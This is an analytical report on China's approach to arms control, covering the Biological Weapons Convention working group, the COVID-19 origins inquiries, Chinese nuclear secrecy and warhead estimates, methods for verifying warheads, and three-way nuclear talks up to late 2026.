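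The group also works by consensus, and countries other than the United States have held it up. In late 2024, Russia blocked a plan for a special conference in 2025 that would have created two new bodies, one for scientific advice and one for cooperation. Members had hoped to finish all their work by the end of 2025, the convention's fiftieth year in force. At the December session that year, delegates got through about 20 pages of a 29-page draft. Russia spoke more often than anyone else, and Guthrie could not tell whether it wanted a better text or was stalling. Iran kept reopening points on which it had no support.

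Russia has also called for a binding protocol with verification, according to SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats*, but its behavior shows that a state can make such a call and still be obstructive. China has been less obstructive. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia, not China, as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. China could make its support more convincing by pressing these two partners as openly as it criticizes Washington.

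American policy has become less clear. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify the convention, and DiNanno attended an event about the idea in Geneva that December. In February 2026, however, the United States wanted future verification talks to cover only the convention's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Many delegations objected, some because they also wanted to verify compliance with the promise of peaceful cooperation (CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026)). In August, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". It now seems to want some form of verification, but not necessarily a treaty. China wants a treaty but has not specified how verification would work.

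China took one of its more visible stands in the group over the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for biologists that involves no inspection. Chinese and foreign scientists drew up the guidelines in 2021. The United States argued for endorsing them in 2022 but by August 2026 wanted to delete the sentence that mentioned them. China had already given up the word "endorse" and said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

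By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on about 93% of the text, including most of the passage on what verification talks should cover. They also settled a paragraph on transfer restrictions, mostly by recalling what earlier conferences had said. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) nonetheless described export controls as deeply contested, with only five negotiating days left.

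Those five days began on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the group that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Even if the group succeeded completely, there would be no inspectors soon. The draft proposes that a conference in 2027 create another working group, on compliance and verification. It would cost an estimated $600,000 a year, about 30% of the convention's current budget. Some delegates thought any new organization was at least a decade away even if treaty negotiations started at once.

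Well before then, China could show how much intrusion it would accept. In August 2025, some delegations suggested practice visits, which governments had also tried during the protocol talks. A Chinese offer to host one at a vaccine plant or high-security laboratory would be better evidence than another speech.

### American accusations and China's answer

The State Department has long doubted that China complies with the convention. In its 2005 compliance report, the department judged that China maintained some elements of an offensive biological weapons program. It was more cautious in its 2021 report, which raised concerns about research with possible military uses but said the United States lacked the information to determine whether China had eliminated the program that Washington believes it once had. The department has published little of its evidence, so outsiders cannot easily judge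 whether the facts changed or the department only applied a different standard of proof.

China denies having violated the convention and has responded largely by accusing the United States. It has demanded that Washington open the US Army's biological research center at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and explain its support for laboratories abroad. China also argues that a country with nothing to hide would not block verification. This is a good debating point, but it does not answer the American questions about specific Chinese research.

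In November 2022, Russia asked the Security Council to investigate its claims that the United States had supported biological weapons work in Ukraine. Only China and Russia voted in favor. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. China was thus willing to support an investigation on thin evidence when the suspects were the United States and Ukraine.

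China does support the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons. It has nominated experts and laboratories and hosted laboratory exercises. But the mechanism deals with alleged attacks, not with suspicious research or production, so it would not settle the American accusations.

### The second COVID-19 study

The dispute over the origins of COVID-19 is the closest China has come to facing a demand for biological inspection while under suspicion. In April 2020, Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested giving the World Health Organization (WHO) powers like those of weapons inspectors. China reacted angrily. The next month it imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley, calling them an anti-dumping measure.

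China did accept a milder arrangement. It supported a WHO resolution in May 2020 that called for studying the virus's origins, and in early 2021 it admitted an international team for four weeks, two of them in quarantine. Seventeen Chinese and 17 foreign experts conducted the study jointly. The team visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but China did not hand over the full raw data on early patients. The joint report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said this possibility needed more investigation.

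In July 2021, Tedros proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in the area of the first known cases. On 22 July, Zeng Yixin, a vice minister of China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan and said it showed "arrogance toward science". China argued that the next studies should look in other countries. In June 2025, a WHO advisory group reported that China had still not provided genetic sequences from many early patients, or the information the group had requested about animals in the markets and about work and safety at the Wuhan laboratories. The group thought the available evidence favored natural spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident.

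China refused a request from the WHO, which had no legal right to audit a laboratory, rather than an inspection required by a treaty. The plan would not have placed the same obligation on American laboratories, and there were no agreed rules for protecting sensitive information or for deciding when the inquiry was over. The inquiry also concerned a possible accidental leak, which would not violate the Biological Weapons Convention if the research was peaceful. Under a protocol, China would have agreed to the procedures in advance, and refusing would have put it in breach of a treaty.

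A protocol might not have produced an inspection either. The 2001 draft did not treat natural outbreaks as grounds for an investigation, so governments would first have argued over whether this one was natural. Under a green light rule, which requires the council to vote in favor of an investigation before it can proceed, China could then have blocked one if enough friendly members withheld their votes.

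The refusal still helps show what China protects. Patient records and virus sequences from 2019 would reveal little about China's military, and experts could have examined the records without learning patients' names, so China's leaders probably feared blame more than espionage. Managed access can hide secret formulas or equipment, but it cannot protect a government from an embarrassing finding.

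## Why China keeps its warhead numbers secret

China has never published the number of its nuclear warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has about 620, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Chinese scholars defend the secrecy by arguing that a country with few weapons has to hide them from a country with many. That argument was strong when China had a couple of hundred warheads and is weaker now, though parts of it still hold.

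### What China discloses

China says much more about when it would use nuclear weapons than about the weapons themselves. In *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (April 2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs claimed that the country practices "maximum nuclear transparency without compromising national security". The ministry named the missiles that China had shown at a parade in September 2025 and said that China's forces normally keep a "moderate" level of alert. It did not say how many warheads or missiles China has, and instead offered the country's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first as a form of transparency.

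Other information comes out by accident or through leaks. Wu Riqiang, a former missile designer who now teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives several examples in a chapter of Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016). In 2010, local media in Shaoguan reported that city leaders had welcomed a newly arrived military unit. Foreign analysts already knew that the unit's number belonged to a missile brigade, so they learned where the brigade had moved. In 2014, a provincial environmental agency mentioned the DF-41 missile on its website before the government had acknowledged that it existed.

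### How analysts reach 620

Kristensen and his colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists count China's launchers from satellite images, parade videos and Pentagon reports, then estimate how many have a nuclear role and how many warheads each would carry. The table groups the figures from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

| Weapons | Launchers | Warheads | Main assumption |
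| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missiles for three new silo fields | 320 | 150 | China has made about half the warheads these silos will eventually get |
| Other intercontinental missiles | 155 | 259 | Some types carry up to three or five warheads each |
| DF-26 intermediate-range missiles | 300 | 100 | A third of the launchers have a nuclear role |
| Submarine missiles | 72 | 72 | One warhead each |
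| Bombers | 20 | 20 | One warhead per aircraft on average |
| Weapons not yet in service | n/a | 19 | China makes some warheads in advance |
| Total | 867 | 620 | |

The total is sensitive to these assumptions. It would fall by 104 warheads if the missiles that can carry several had only one each, and rise by 50 if half the DF-26 launchers had a nuclear role.

The new silos are the weakest part of the estimate. Kristensen and colleagues could match the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 warheads only by assigning a large number of warheads to these silos. Their estimate of 620 is therefore partly an independent count and partly an attempt to make sense of an American intelligence figure whose basis remains secret.

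China's stock of nuclear material sets a rough upper limit on how many warheads it can have. In 2023, the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated that China had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think this could support about 1,000 warheads, or 2.9 kg of plutonium each. To build many more, China would need to produce more material. By some estimates, two new fast reactors could supply 330 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for over 110 more warheads annually at the same amount per warhead. China says the reactors are purely civilian.

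The Pentagon seems to have forecast more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 mostly by extrapolating growth between 2019 and 2023. From 620 in mid-2026, China would have to add about 85 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030. That is possible, but the Pentagon reported that production slowed in 2024, and since 2023 it has not repeated an earlier forecast of 1,500 by 2035.

American forecasts of China's arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984, the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999, it projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate for that year was in the low 200s. Schneider (2026) argues in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* that current estimates are too low. He quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US nuclear forces, who said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every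 previous estimate". That is true of recent estimates but not of those from the 1980s and 1990s.

### The argument for secrecy

Wu's 2016 chapter contains one of the clearest versions of the Chinese argument, which has three steps:

1. A small nuclear force deters an attack only if some of it would survive a first strike.
2. It will survive only if the attacker cannot find or count all the weapons.
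3. Publishing numbers and locations therefore helps the stronger side, which has enough weapons to destroy everything it can find.

A country hides its missiles' locations so that an attacker won't know where to aim. Hiding the total number also helps, because the attacker then can't be sure it has found every missile. Suppose a country has 20 missiles and its enemy has found all 20. If the country has published the total, the enemy knows it has found them all. Otherwise, the enemy has to worry about a 21st missile that could destroy one of its cities.

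Wu contrasts China with the other nuclear powers. The United States and Russia could tell each other where their missiles were because each had too many for the other to destroy. Britain and France can publish their warhead numbers because each always keeps a quiet submarine at sea. In 2016, China had a small arsenal, noisy submarines and land-based missiles that were usually not on alert. Because it could not be sure of retaliating after an attack, it relied on its rivals' uncertainty about whether it could.

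### What silos and satellites have changed

A nuclear force has to survive an attack in order to deter one, and Chinese strategists add that the surviving missiles must also get past American missile defenses. *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu 2025) gives this as one reason they still worry about survival, even though China's arsenal grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025. Golden Dome, the missile defense program the United States launched in 2025, adds to the worry. Rust points out, however, that building more missiles and decoys is much cheaper than building defenses against them.

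Of the reasons given for secrecy, the claim that China's nuclear forces must stay hidden to survive has weakened the most. China's 320 new silos stand about three kilometers apart in open desert, where commercial satellites can photograph them. Their protection comes mainly from their number. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each silo would need 640, about two-fifths of the 1,550 that the New START treaty let the United States deploy until February 2026. China also has mobile missiles that can shelter in tunnels across large mountain areas. Kristensen and colleagues think even a large nuclear power could not destroy them all.

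But China now also has a reason to hide which of its silos contain missiles. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100. Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, though they may have missed it. If China revealed which 100 silos were full, an attacker would need only 200 warheads to target them, instead of 640 to target every silo. Revealing the total size of the arsenal would help an attacker much less.

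Li Bin, a Chinese physicist who took part in the test ban talks, expected a change of this kind. As Wu reports in the Li and Zhao volume, Li argued that the survival of China's weapons would come to depend on uncertainty about their location rather than their number. He also thought that commercial satellites had made some kinds of concealment pointless. A more cautious Chinese planner could conclude instead that the secrets satellites cannot reveal now matter even more.

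Secrecy can also hurt the weaker side. One American research team thought China might have 3,000 warheads. Wu called such guesses irresponsible, since China had produced only enough nuclear material for a few hundred, but he had to rely on outside estimates to rebut them. By 2025, he was reporting that American strategists were discussing whether to deploy more warheads to target the new silos. An official ceiling might have slightly weakened the case for doing so, although the 320 silos probably alarmed the strategists more than the lack of a number.

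Wu has since become more critical of China's approach. He still thinks secrecy made sense for a weak nuclear power, but he now wants Beijing to put more weight on reassuring others. In return, he wants Washington to accept that it cannot escape Chinese retaliation and to limit weapons that threaten China's ability to retaliate. Wu expects little progress without these US steps, because Chinese strategists will not see reducing nuclear risks as a shared interest until they are confident that their own forces would survive an attack.

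Other Chinese critics think some of the secrecy never had much to do with survival. Yang Chengjun, whom Wu cites in the 2016 chapter, thought excessive secrecy showed a lack of confidence. Wu noted that the missile force's headquarters did not appear on any map, even though senior American officials had visited it. He blamed habit and the lack of any procedure for declassifying information. According to Semafor's summary of the views of Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know their own government's nuclear strategy, which the need to hide targets from the United States cannot fully explain.

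### Numbers, locations and designs

Wu's 2016 chapter lists the disclosures that would hurt China: the exact number of its warheads, where it stores and deploys them, and the precise range, accuracy, flight path and guidance of its missiles. He thought China could safely reveal the rough size of its arsenal, the names of its missiles and the fact that it had tested them, and he proposed that it publish a ceiling of 300 or 500 warheads.

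The estimated arsenal has since passed both figures. A new ceiling would have to be higher, and if it left room for growth, it would partly reveal China's plans, which the government has never published. Revealing those plans may now be a bigger obstacle than the fear of a first strike.

Different agreements would require China to share different secrets.

| Secret | What it would tell an attacker | Agreement that would require sharing it |
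| --- | --- | --- |
| Total number | Whether it has found everything | A ceiling on warheads |
| Locations | Where to aim | Inspections of missiles or stored warheads |
| Designs | How to copy or defeat a warhead | Monitored dismantlement, unless inspectors' instruments hide the design |

Some arms control measures don't require China to disclose how many warheads it has. China and Russia have notified each other of missile launches under a 2009 agreement, and China also told the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

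A ceiling on warheads would be unusually hard to check in China. New START counted the warheads on deployed missiles, but China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage. Kristensen and colleagues think only about 34 may be on missiles. Inspectors would need access to the storage sites, including the central one in the Qinling mountains, so China could not prove its numbers without revealing some of its most sensitive locations.

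Specialists have proposed encryption as a partial solution. China would hand over an encrypted list of its sites and what each contains. Inspectors would pick an entry at random, and China would decrypt only that entry and let them visit the site. China could not change the other entries afterwards. Each visit would still reveal a location, and the method would not find warheads that China had left off the list.

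Limits on missiles would be easier to check than limits on warheads, since satellites can already count silos. The DF-26 complicates this because it can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Inspectors could hold a neutron detector near a warhead that China declared conventional, as New START allowed American and Russian inspectors to do with objects declared non-nuclear. A reading no higher than natural background would reveal nothing about China's nuclear designs.

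Secrecy about designs is the easiest to defend. China's foreign ministry argues that disclosing sensitive information could help weapons spread to more countries. The United States keeps its designs secret for the same reason.

### How to check a warhead without revealing its design

Suppose a treaty requires China to dismantle 50 warheads. Inspectors would need to know that the warheads were real and not dummies. Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays with characteristic energies, and plutonium also gives off neutrons. Detailed measurements of this radiation could identify the material, but they could also reveal its amount and arrangement in the warhead.

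**Attribute tests** check for a short list of agreed properties, which might be whether an object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is pure enough for weapons, and whether there is at least half a kilogram of it. The two sides set the minimum well below what a real warhead contains, so passing does not reveal the true amount. However, a lump of weapons plutonium in a box could also pass. Uranium is harder to test for because its main gamma rays are weak and easy to block.

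**Template comparison** is harder to fool. Inspectors measure one warhead they trust to be genuine, then check whether others of the same type give the same reading. Finding that first warhead is the hard part. With American or Russian weapons, inspectors could choose one at random from a missile on duty, which is unlikely to carry a dummy. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, so inspectors there would have less reason to trust the first one.

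Both methods collect secret data, so the equipment needs an **information barrier**. The detector and a simple computer sit inside a sealed box, which shows inspectors only a green light for a pass or a red light for a failure. The host worries that the box may secretly store or transmit the data, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green every time. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. They can also test the box on objects whose contents both sides know.

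A newer kind of template comparison avoids recording the secret. The host loads each detector in advance with a hidden number of counts, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total, say 10,000. If the warhead will add 3,000 counts to one detector and 4,500 to another, the host loads them with 7,000 and 5,500. The inspectors see 10,000 on every detector and learn nothing about the design, whereas a dummy would produce uneven totals. The host could cheat by choosing counts that suit a dummy, so it must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on the trusted warhead and which on the one they are testing.

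Governments have tested some of this equipment, but no treaty has yet used it to confirm that warheads have been dismantled. Even if it worked perfectly, it would protect only warhead designs, and China would still have to decide how much to reveal about numbers and locations.

Chinese weapons scientists know these methods well. Physicists at the China Academy of Engineering Physics have published research on template comparison. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports "long-term, in-depth studies" of verification techniques and procedures, but does not describe any particular instrument or trial. China has also taken part in two UN expert groups on verifying disarmament.

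The ministry adds that countries should not develop verification measures separately from specific treaties. This position is partly sensible, because what inspectors need to measure depends on what a treaty limits. It also means that China can study verification indefinitely without agreeing to let anyone inspect a Chinese warhead.

### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

China and the United States once had a program that might have led to joint work on these problems. It grew out of visits Yang Fujia arranged from the early 1980s. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, took part in many of the later exchanges. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how open the Chinese were. They let Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, take rock samples home from Lop Nur. When five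 Americans visited in June 1990, the Chinese knew that only two of them were full-fledged weapons scientists.

China's arsenal was much smaller then, so by the survival argument it seemingly needed even more secrecy. Wu's explanation is that the two countries trusted each other more. It probably also mattered that the Americans mainly visited laboratories and test sites, since those visits would not have helped them find China's missiles in a war.

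The access was not equal. When a Chinese delegation toured the three American weapons laboratories in February 1994, it asked to see the Nevada test site in return for the 1990 visit to Lop Nur, but the US Energy Department refused. China's openness had limits too. In October 1994, Hecker and four colleagues spent several days with the weapons designers at their base in Mianyang, and he learned only later that China had carried out a nuclear test that week.

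A formal program began after the State Department approved it in July 1994, with each side paying its own way. Prindle (1998), who managed the China programs at Sandia, another of the American weapons laboratories, wrote in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* that one aim was to show how a country could share selected information about nuclear material while protecting its secrets. Hecker had wanted broader scientific cooperation, including on warhead safety, but officials in Washington, worried about espionage, limited the program to safeguards and arms control.

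The main joint project was a week-long demonstration near Beijing in June 1998. Scientists installed alarms, entry controls and accounting software in a vault that held real nuclear material. The Chinese supplied instruments that measured the material without opening its containers. Attribute tests use the same kinds of measurement, but nobody in the program measured a warhead. The two sides were also discussing a joint experiment on remotely monitoring stored weapons material.

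Some Chinese institutes were more cautious. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined to join a study of seismic signals from mining blasts. Prindle reports that it feared giving away data that would help Americans work out the yields of past Chinese tests.

The program collapsed in 1999 after a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. China called the accusations groundless. In 1995, a Chinese man had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine warhead. Investigators focused on Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information, and the judge apologized to him. Hecker thinks Lee's security violations were serious, but that Americans greatly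 exaggerate how much theft contributed to China's nuclear program.

*Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a paper from the American laboratories, replied that strict controls had governed the exchanges from the start. The formal program's workshops began only in 1996, which is also evidence against blaming the program for the loss of the W-88 information but does not rule out a leak through earlier visits.

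Later American attempts to revive the exchanges failed. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that Hui Zhang, a physicist at Harvard, had urged the two countries to start again with less sensitive topics. Cooperation on protecting civilian nuclear material has done better. According to China's foreign ministry, a joint center has held more than 300 events with more than 12,000 participants over the past ten years. In 2026, officials reportedly discussed laboratory visits that could bring the two countries' weapons scientists back together. Any joint work on authenticating warheads would depend on those scientists.

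## Nuclear limits and three-way talks with the United States and Russia

Since 2019, the United States has asked China to join it and Russia in negotiating limits on nuclear weapons. China has refused each time, arguing mainly that the countries with the largest arsenals must cut first. In November 2026, China agreed to a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks, which commits it to much less than the negotiations the United States wanted.

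### How large a cut would be enough

In 1982 China asked the superpowers to halve their arsenals, and they have since cut them by much more than that. The American stockpile has shrunk from roughly 23,000 warheads to about 3,700, and Russia's from more than 30,000 to about 4,300. But China also wanted them to stop modernizing their weapons, and both are still doing so, which lets China argue that its conditions remain unmet. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how large a cut would satisfy China now.

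China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States or Russia, but the gap is shrinking. Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, describes China's stockpile as nearly ten times smaller than theirs, a comparison that seems to include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Without those, the American stockpile is about six times the estimated size of China's. The ratio would fall below four to one if China reached 1,000 warheads by 2030 and the American stockpile did not change. China's argument that it is in a different class weakens as it builds more warheads, though four to one would still be a large gap.

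### The invitations of 2019 and 2020

In April 2019, President Trump told his officials to seek a new agreement covering China as well as Russia. The next month, the Chinese foreign ministry ruled out three-way disarmament negotiations. In December, the State Department invited China to a separate two-way dialogue on strategic security. China declined that too, so Russia's presence was not its only objection.

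Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy, then invited China to join American and Russian negotiators in Vienna in June 2020. When China sent no one, he posted a photograph of empty chairs behind Chinese flags. Fu Cong, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, mocked the display. In July he said China would gladly take part if the United States cut its nuclear arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen.

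Besides pointing to the gap in numbers, Chinese officials said that China kept its forces at the minimum it needed and had promised not to use nuclear weapons first. They also accused Washington of using China as an excuse to abandon New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The accusation had some basis, because the Trump administration spent much of 2020 resisting a simple extension of the treaty, arguing that a new agreement should include China. President Biden extended New START for five years in February 2021, without China.

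### One meeting and a suspension

The two governments held talks on nuclear arms control in Washington on 6 November 2023, their first in nearly five years. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, met Sun Xiaobo, Fu's successor. The American side asked for more openness about China's arsenal and suggested practical steps to reduce the risk of war.

There was no second meeting. In July 2024, China suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. A Chinese official said that Washington had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" the talks needed, as Feng recounts. But two months earlier, Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, had told the US Senate that China had declined a follow-up meeting and had not given a substantive answer to the American suggestions. The suspension seems to have formally ended talks that had already stalled.

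Feng considers China's habit of tying one dispute to another a classic diplomatic tactic. The United States did something similar when it broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Chinese officials would probably say that Taiwan matters at least as much to them as Ukraine does to Washington.

### From the end of New START to the October statements

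New START expired in February 2026. Inspections under it had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The expiry removed the legal limits, but most of the checking had ended years before. According to Feng, Trump was convinced that he could now bring Xi Jinping, China's president, into a new binding agreement.

In September, American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that the administration had been quietly talking to China about its growing arsenal and the alleged test at Lop Nur, according to *Arms Control Today*. Xi visited Washington the same month. The White House said that Trump had argued for three-way arms control talks during the visit, according to Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. The White House did not say that Xi had accepted.

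China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the Washington summit had advanced "strategic stability" (PTI, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026). American arms controllers usually use the term to mean that neither side would gain by striking first. Chinese leaders now also use it to describe the whole relationship between the two countries, so Wang's remark is poor evidence of progress on nuclear weapons.

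In the week of 5 October, officials from the five recognized nuclear powers met in New York. France, which chairs the group, had proposed an agenda in April that included talks on strategic stability and a moratorium on producing nuclear material for weapons. None of the five governments has said what they discussed, according to Arms Control Today.

On 15 October, China's embassy in Washington said consultations on arms control were possible if the United States created the right conditions, especially by respecting China's key interests, according to Sputnik's report of the briefing. The next day, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that asking China to join disarmament negotiations at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to Phoenix Television. The two statements are consistent if the embassy meant discussions like the one in 2023 and Mao meant bargaining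 over numbers.

Also on 16 October, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, called for "drastic and substantive reductions" by the state with the largest arsenal, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). He clearly meant the United States, since he then criticized an American phrase about having the world's most robust deterrent. Russia's stockpile is somewhat larger by most outside estimates, but Li did not single it out.

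### What the three presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. Their joint statement has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. The nuclear point is two sentences long in the text published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). One reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The other says the three countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

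The first sentence repeats a formula that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on in 1985 and that the five recognized nuclear powers repeated in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The promise of a three-way dialogue is new, but the statement gives no date, place or level for it. The statement sets no limits on weapons, does not provide for data exchanges, inspections or visits to test sites, and does not mention negotiating a treaty.

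Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Wang promised that the three governments would keep coordinating at working level. He emphasized that the leaders had explained their strategic intentions face to face (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. summit a landmark to go down in history* (2026)). Chinese officials tend to value this kind of reassurance more than figures about weapons.

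According to RIA Novosti, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said on 20 November that the summit might become a starting point, but there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks soon, either with the United States alone or with the United States and China.

### A change of position, or more talk

Xi told the other two presidents that nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time", according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). China has said much the same since 1963. But Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

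This could be the beginning of a change. China accepted a three-way format that it had spent years avoiding, and its president left out the condition it had always attached. Trump also told Fox News that morning that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they reply, "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" If this is accurate, China has said how large an American cut it wants in return for restraint. A cut of 2,000 would remove slightly more than half the American stockpile, which is close to what China asked for in 1982. The United States would still have about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times China's estimated total. Trump is the only source for the figure, though, and he was describing the exchange loosely.

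Feng, writing just before the summit, expected Beijing to talk without making commitments, and quotes Sean King, a consultant, who said, "Beijing wants more nukes, not fewer." In Feng's view, Beijing uses the promise of dialogue, and the threat of leaving it, to win concessions on other issues. Feng's main example is a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan that still awaited Trump's approval almost a year after Congress first cleared it.

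So far the evidence favors Feng's view. Xi could easily have left out the demand for cuts to be polite as host, particularly since it would have embarrassed Putin as well as Trump. Li had repeated the demand only five weeks earlier. And if Trump's account is right, China was still asking for American cuts in private and had dropped the condition only from a speech.

Several things would help tell the two apart. If Trump approves the Taiwan package and China still attends the dialogue, that would be a clear break with its behavior in 2024. China's choice of delegates would also matter. Diplomats can explain policy, but officers from the missile force or scientists from the weapons laboratories would suggest that Beijing wanted to discuss the weapons themselves. A written Chinese proposal with a number in it would be stronger evidence still. Meetings devoted mostly to other countries' nuclear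 programs would show little, because China is already happy to discuss those. Li's October speech, for example, attacked an unnamed country, evidently Japan, for accumulating plutonium.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Another friendly statement there would fit either reading.

### What a treaty could take from New START

A three-way treaty would probably borrow from New START, because American and Russian officials know its procedures well. New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The table shows the main procedures and what China would have to do under each.

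| Procedure | What the United States and Russia did | What China would have to accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data exchange | Twice a year, listed their missiles, launchers, bombers and deployed warheads, base by base | Giving Washington numbers and locations |
| Notifications | Reported changes, such as moving a missile to another base | A running record of how its forces change |
| Serial numbers | Marked each missile and bomber so that inspectors could check it against the list | A label on every missile |
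| Inspections | Allowed up to 18 a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons | Foreign officers inside missile bases |
| Flight test data | Shared recordings from up to five missile launches a year | Revealing something about missile performance |

At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it with the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their exact shape. Checking a single missile can deter cheating because the hosts do not know which one the inspectors will choose. Suppose a base has 50 missiles and the hosts have secretly put extra warheads on ten. One inspection has a 20% chance of finding a violation, and five separate inspections have a 67% chance of finding at least one. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic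 stopped them.

Chinese officials have mostly objected to the negotiations as a whole, so they have had little reason to criticize particular procedures. Their general position on transparency suggests they would resist the data exchange most, because it covers numbers and locations. Keeping the details confidential between governments, as New START did, would not help much, because China most wants to hide them from the United States.

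China already exchanges secret figures and admits foreign officers under its border agreements with Russia and three Central Asian states, but those agreements leave out its strategic missiles.

New START's counting rules would also work oddly for China, because they covered only the warheads actually on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber. Since China keeps nearly all of its warheads in storage, it might have to declare only about 54 (34 on missiles and one for each of 20 bombers) against a limit of 1,550. It could join without giving up anything and leave more than 500 stored warheads uncounted.

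The United States would be very unlikely to accept that. In 2020, the Trump administration wanted a limit on all warheads, including stored ones. New START has no procedure for counting stored warheads, so negotiators would have to invent one.

### Limits that need no warhead count

*Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) suggests several ways around this problem, including a three-way treaty limiting missile launchers and bombers. Each silo could count as one launcher whether or not it held a missile, so China would not have to reveal which silos are loaded.

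Mobile launchers are harder to verify because they can shelter in tunnels. China would probably have to declare how many belong to each base and let inspectors check the number, but it would not have to say where a launcher is on a given day.

Counting launchers would also change how the three countries compare. In September 2022, the last time both sides exchanged full data, the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers and Russia declared 759. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has 567, excluding intermediate-range missiles. By this measure, China is at about 70% of the American level, compared with about 17% in warheads. That would make it much harder for Chinese officials to say that their forces are in a different class. But an equal ceiling of 800 would let China keep everything it has and add more.

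Adding China's 300 launchers for the intermediate-range DF-26 would bring its total to 867, above that ceiling. Only about a third of the DF-26 launchers seem to have a nuclear role, so China would want to exclude at least the rest. The United States would also object to equal ceilings. Many American strategists worry about fighting China and Russia at the same time, and would see a limit of 800 launchers each as leaving the United States with 800 against a combined 1,600. Russia has often said that talks which include China should also include Britain and France.

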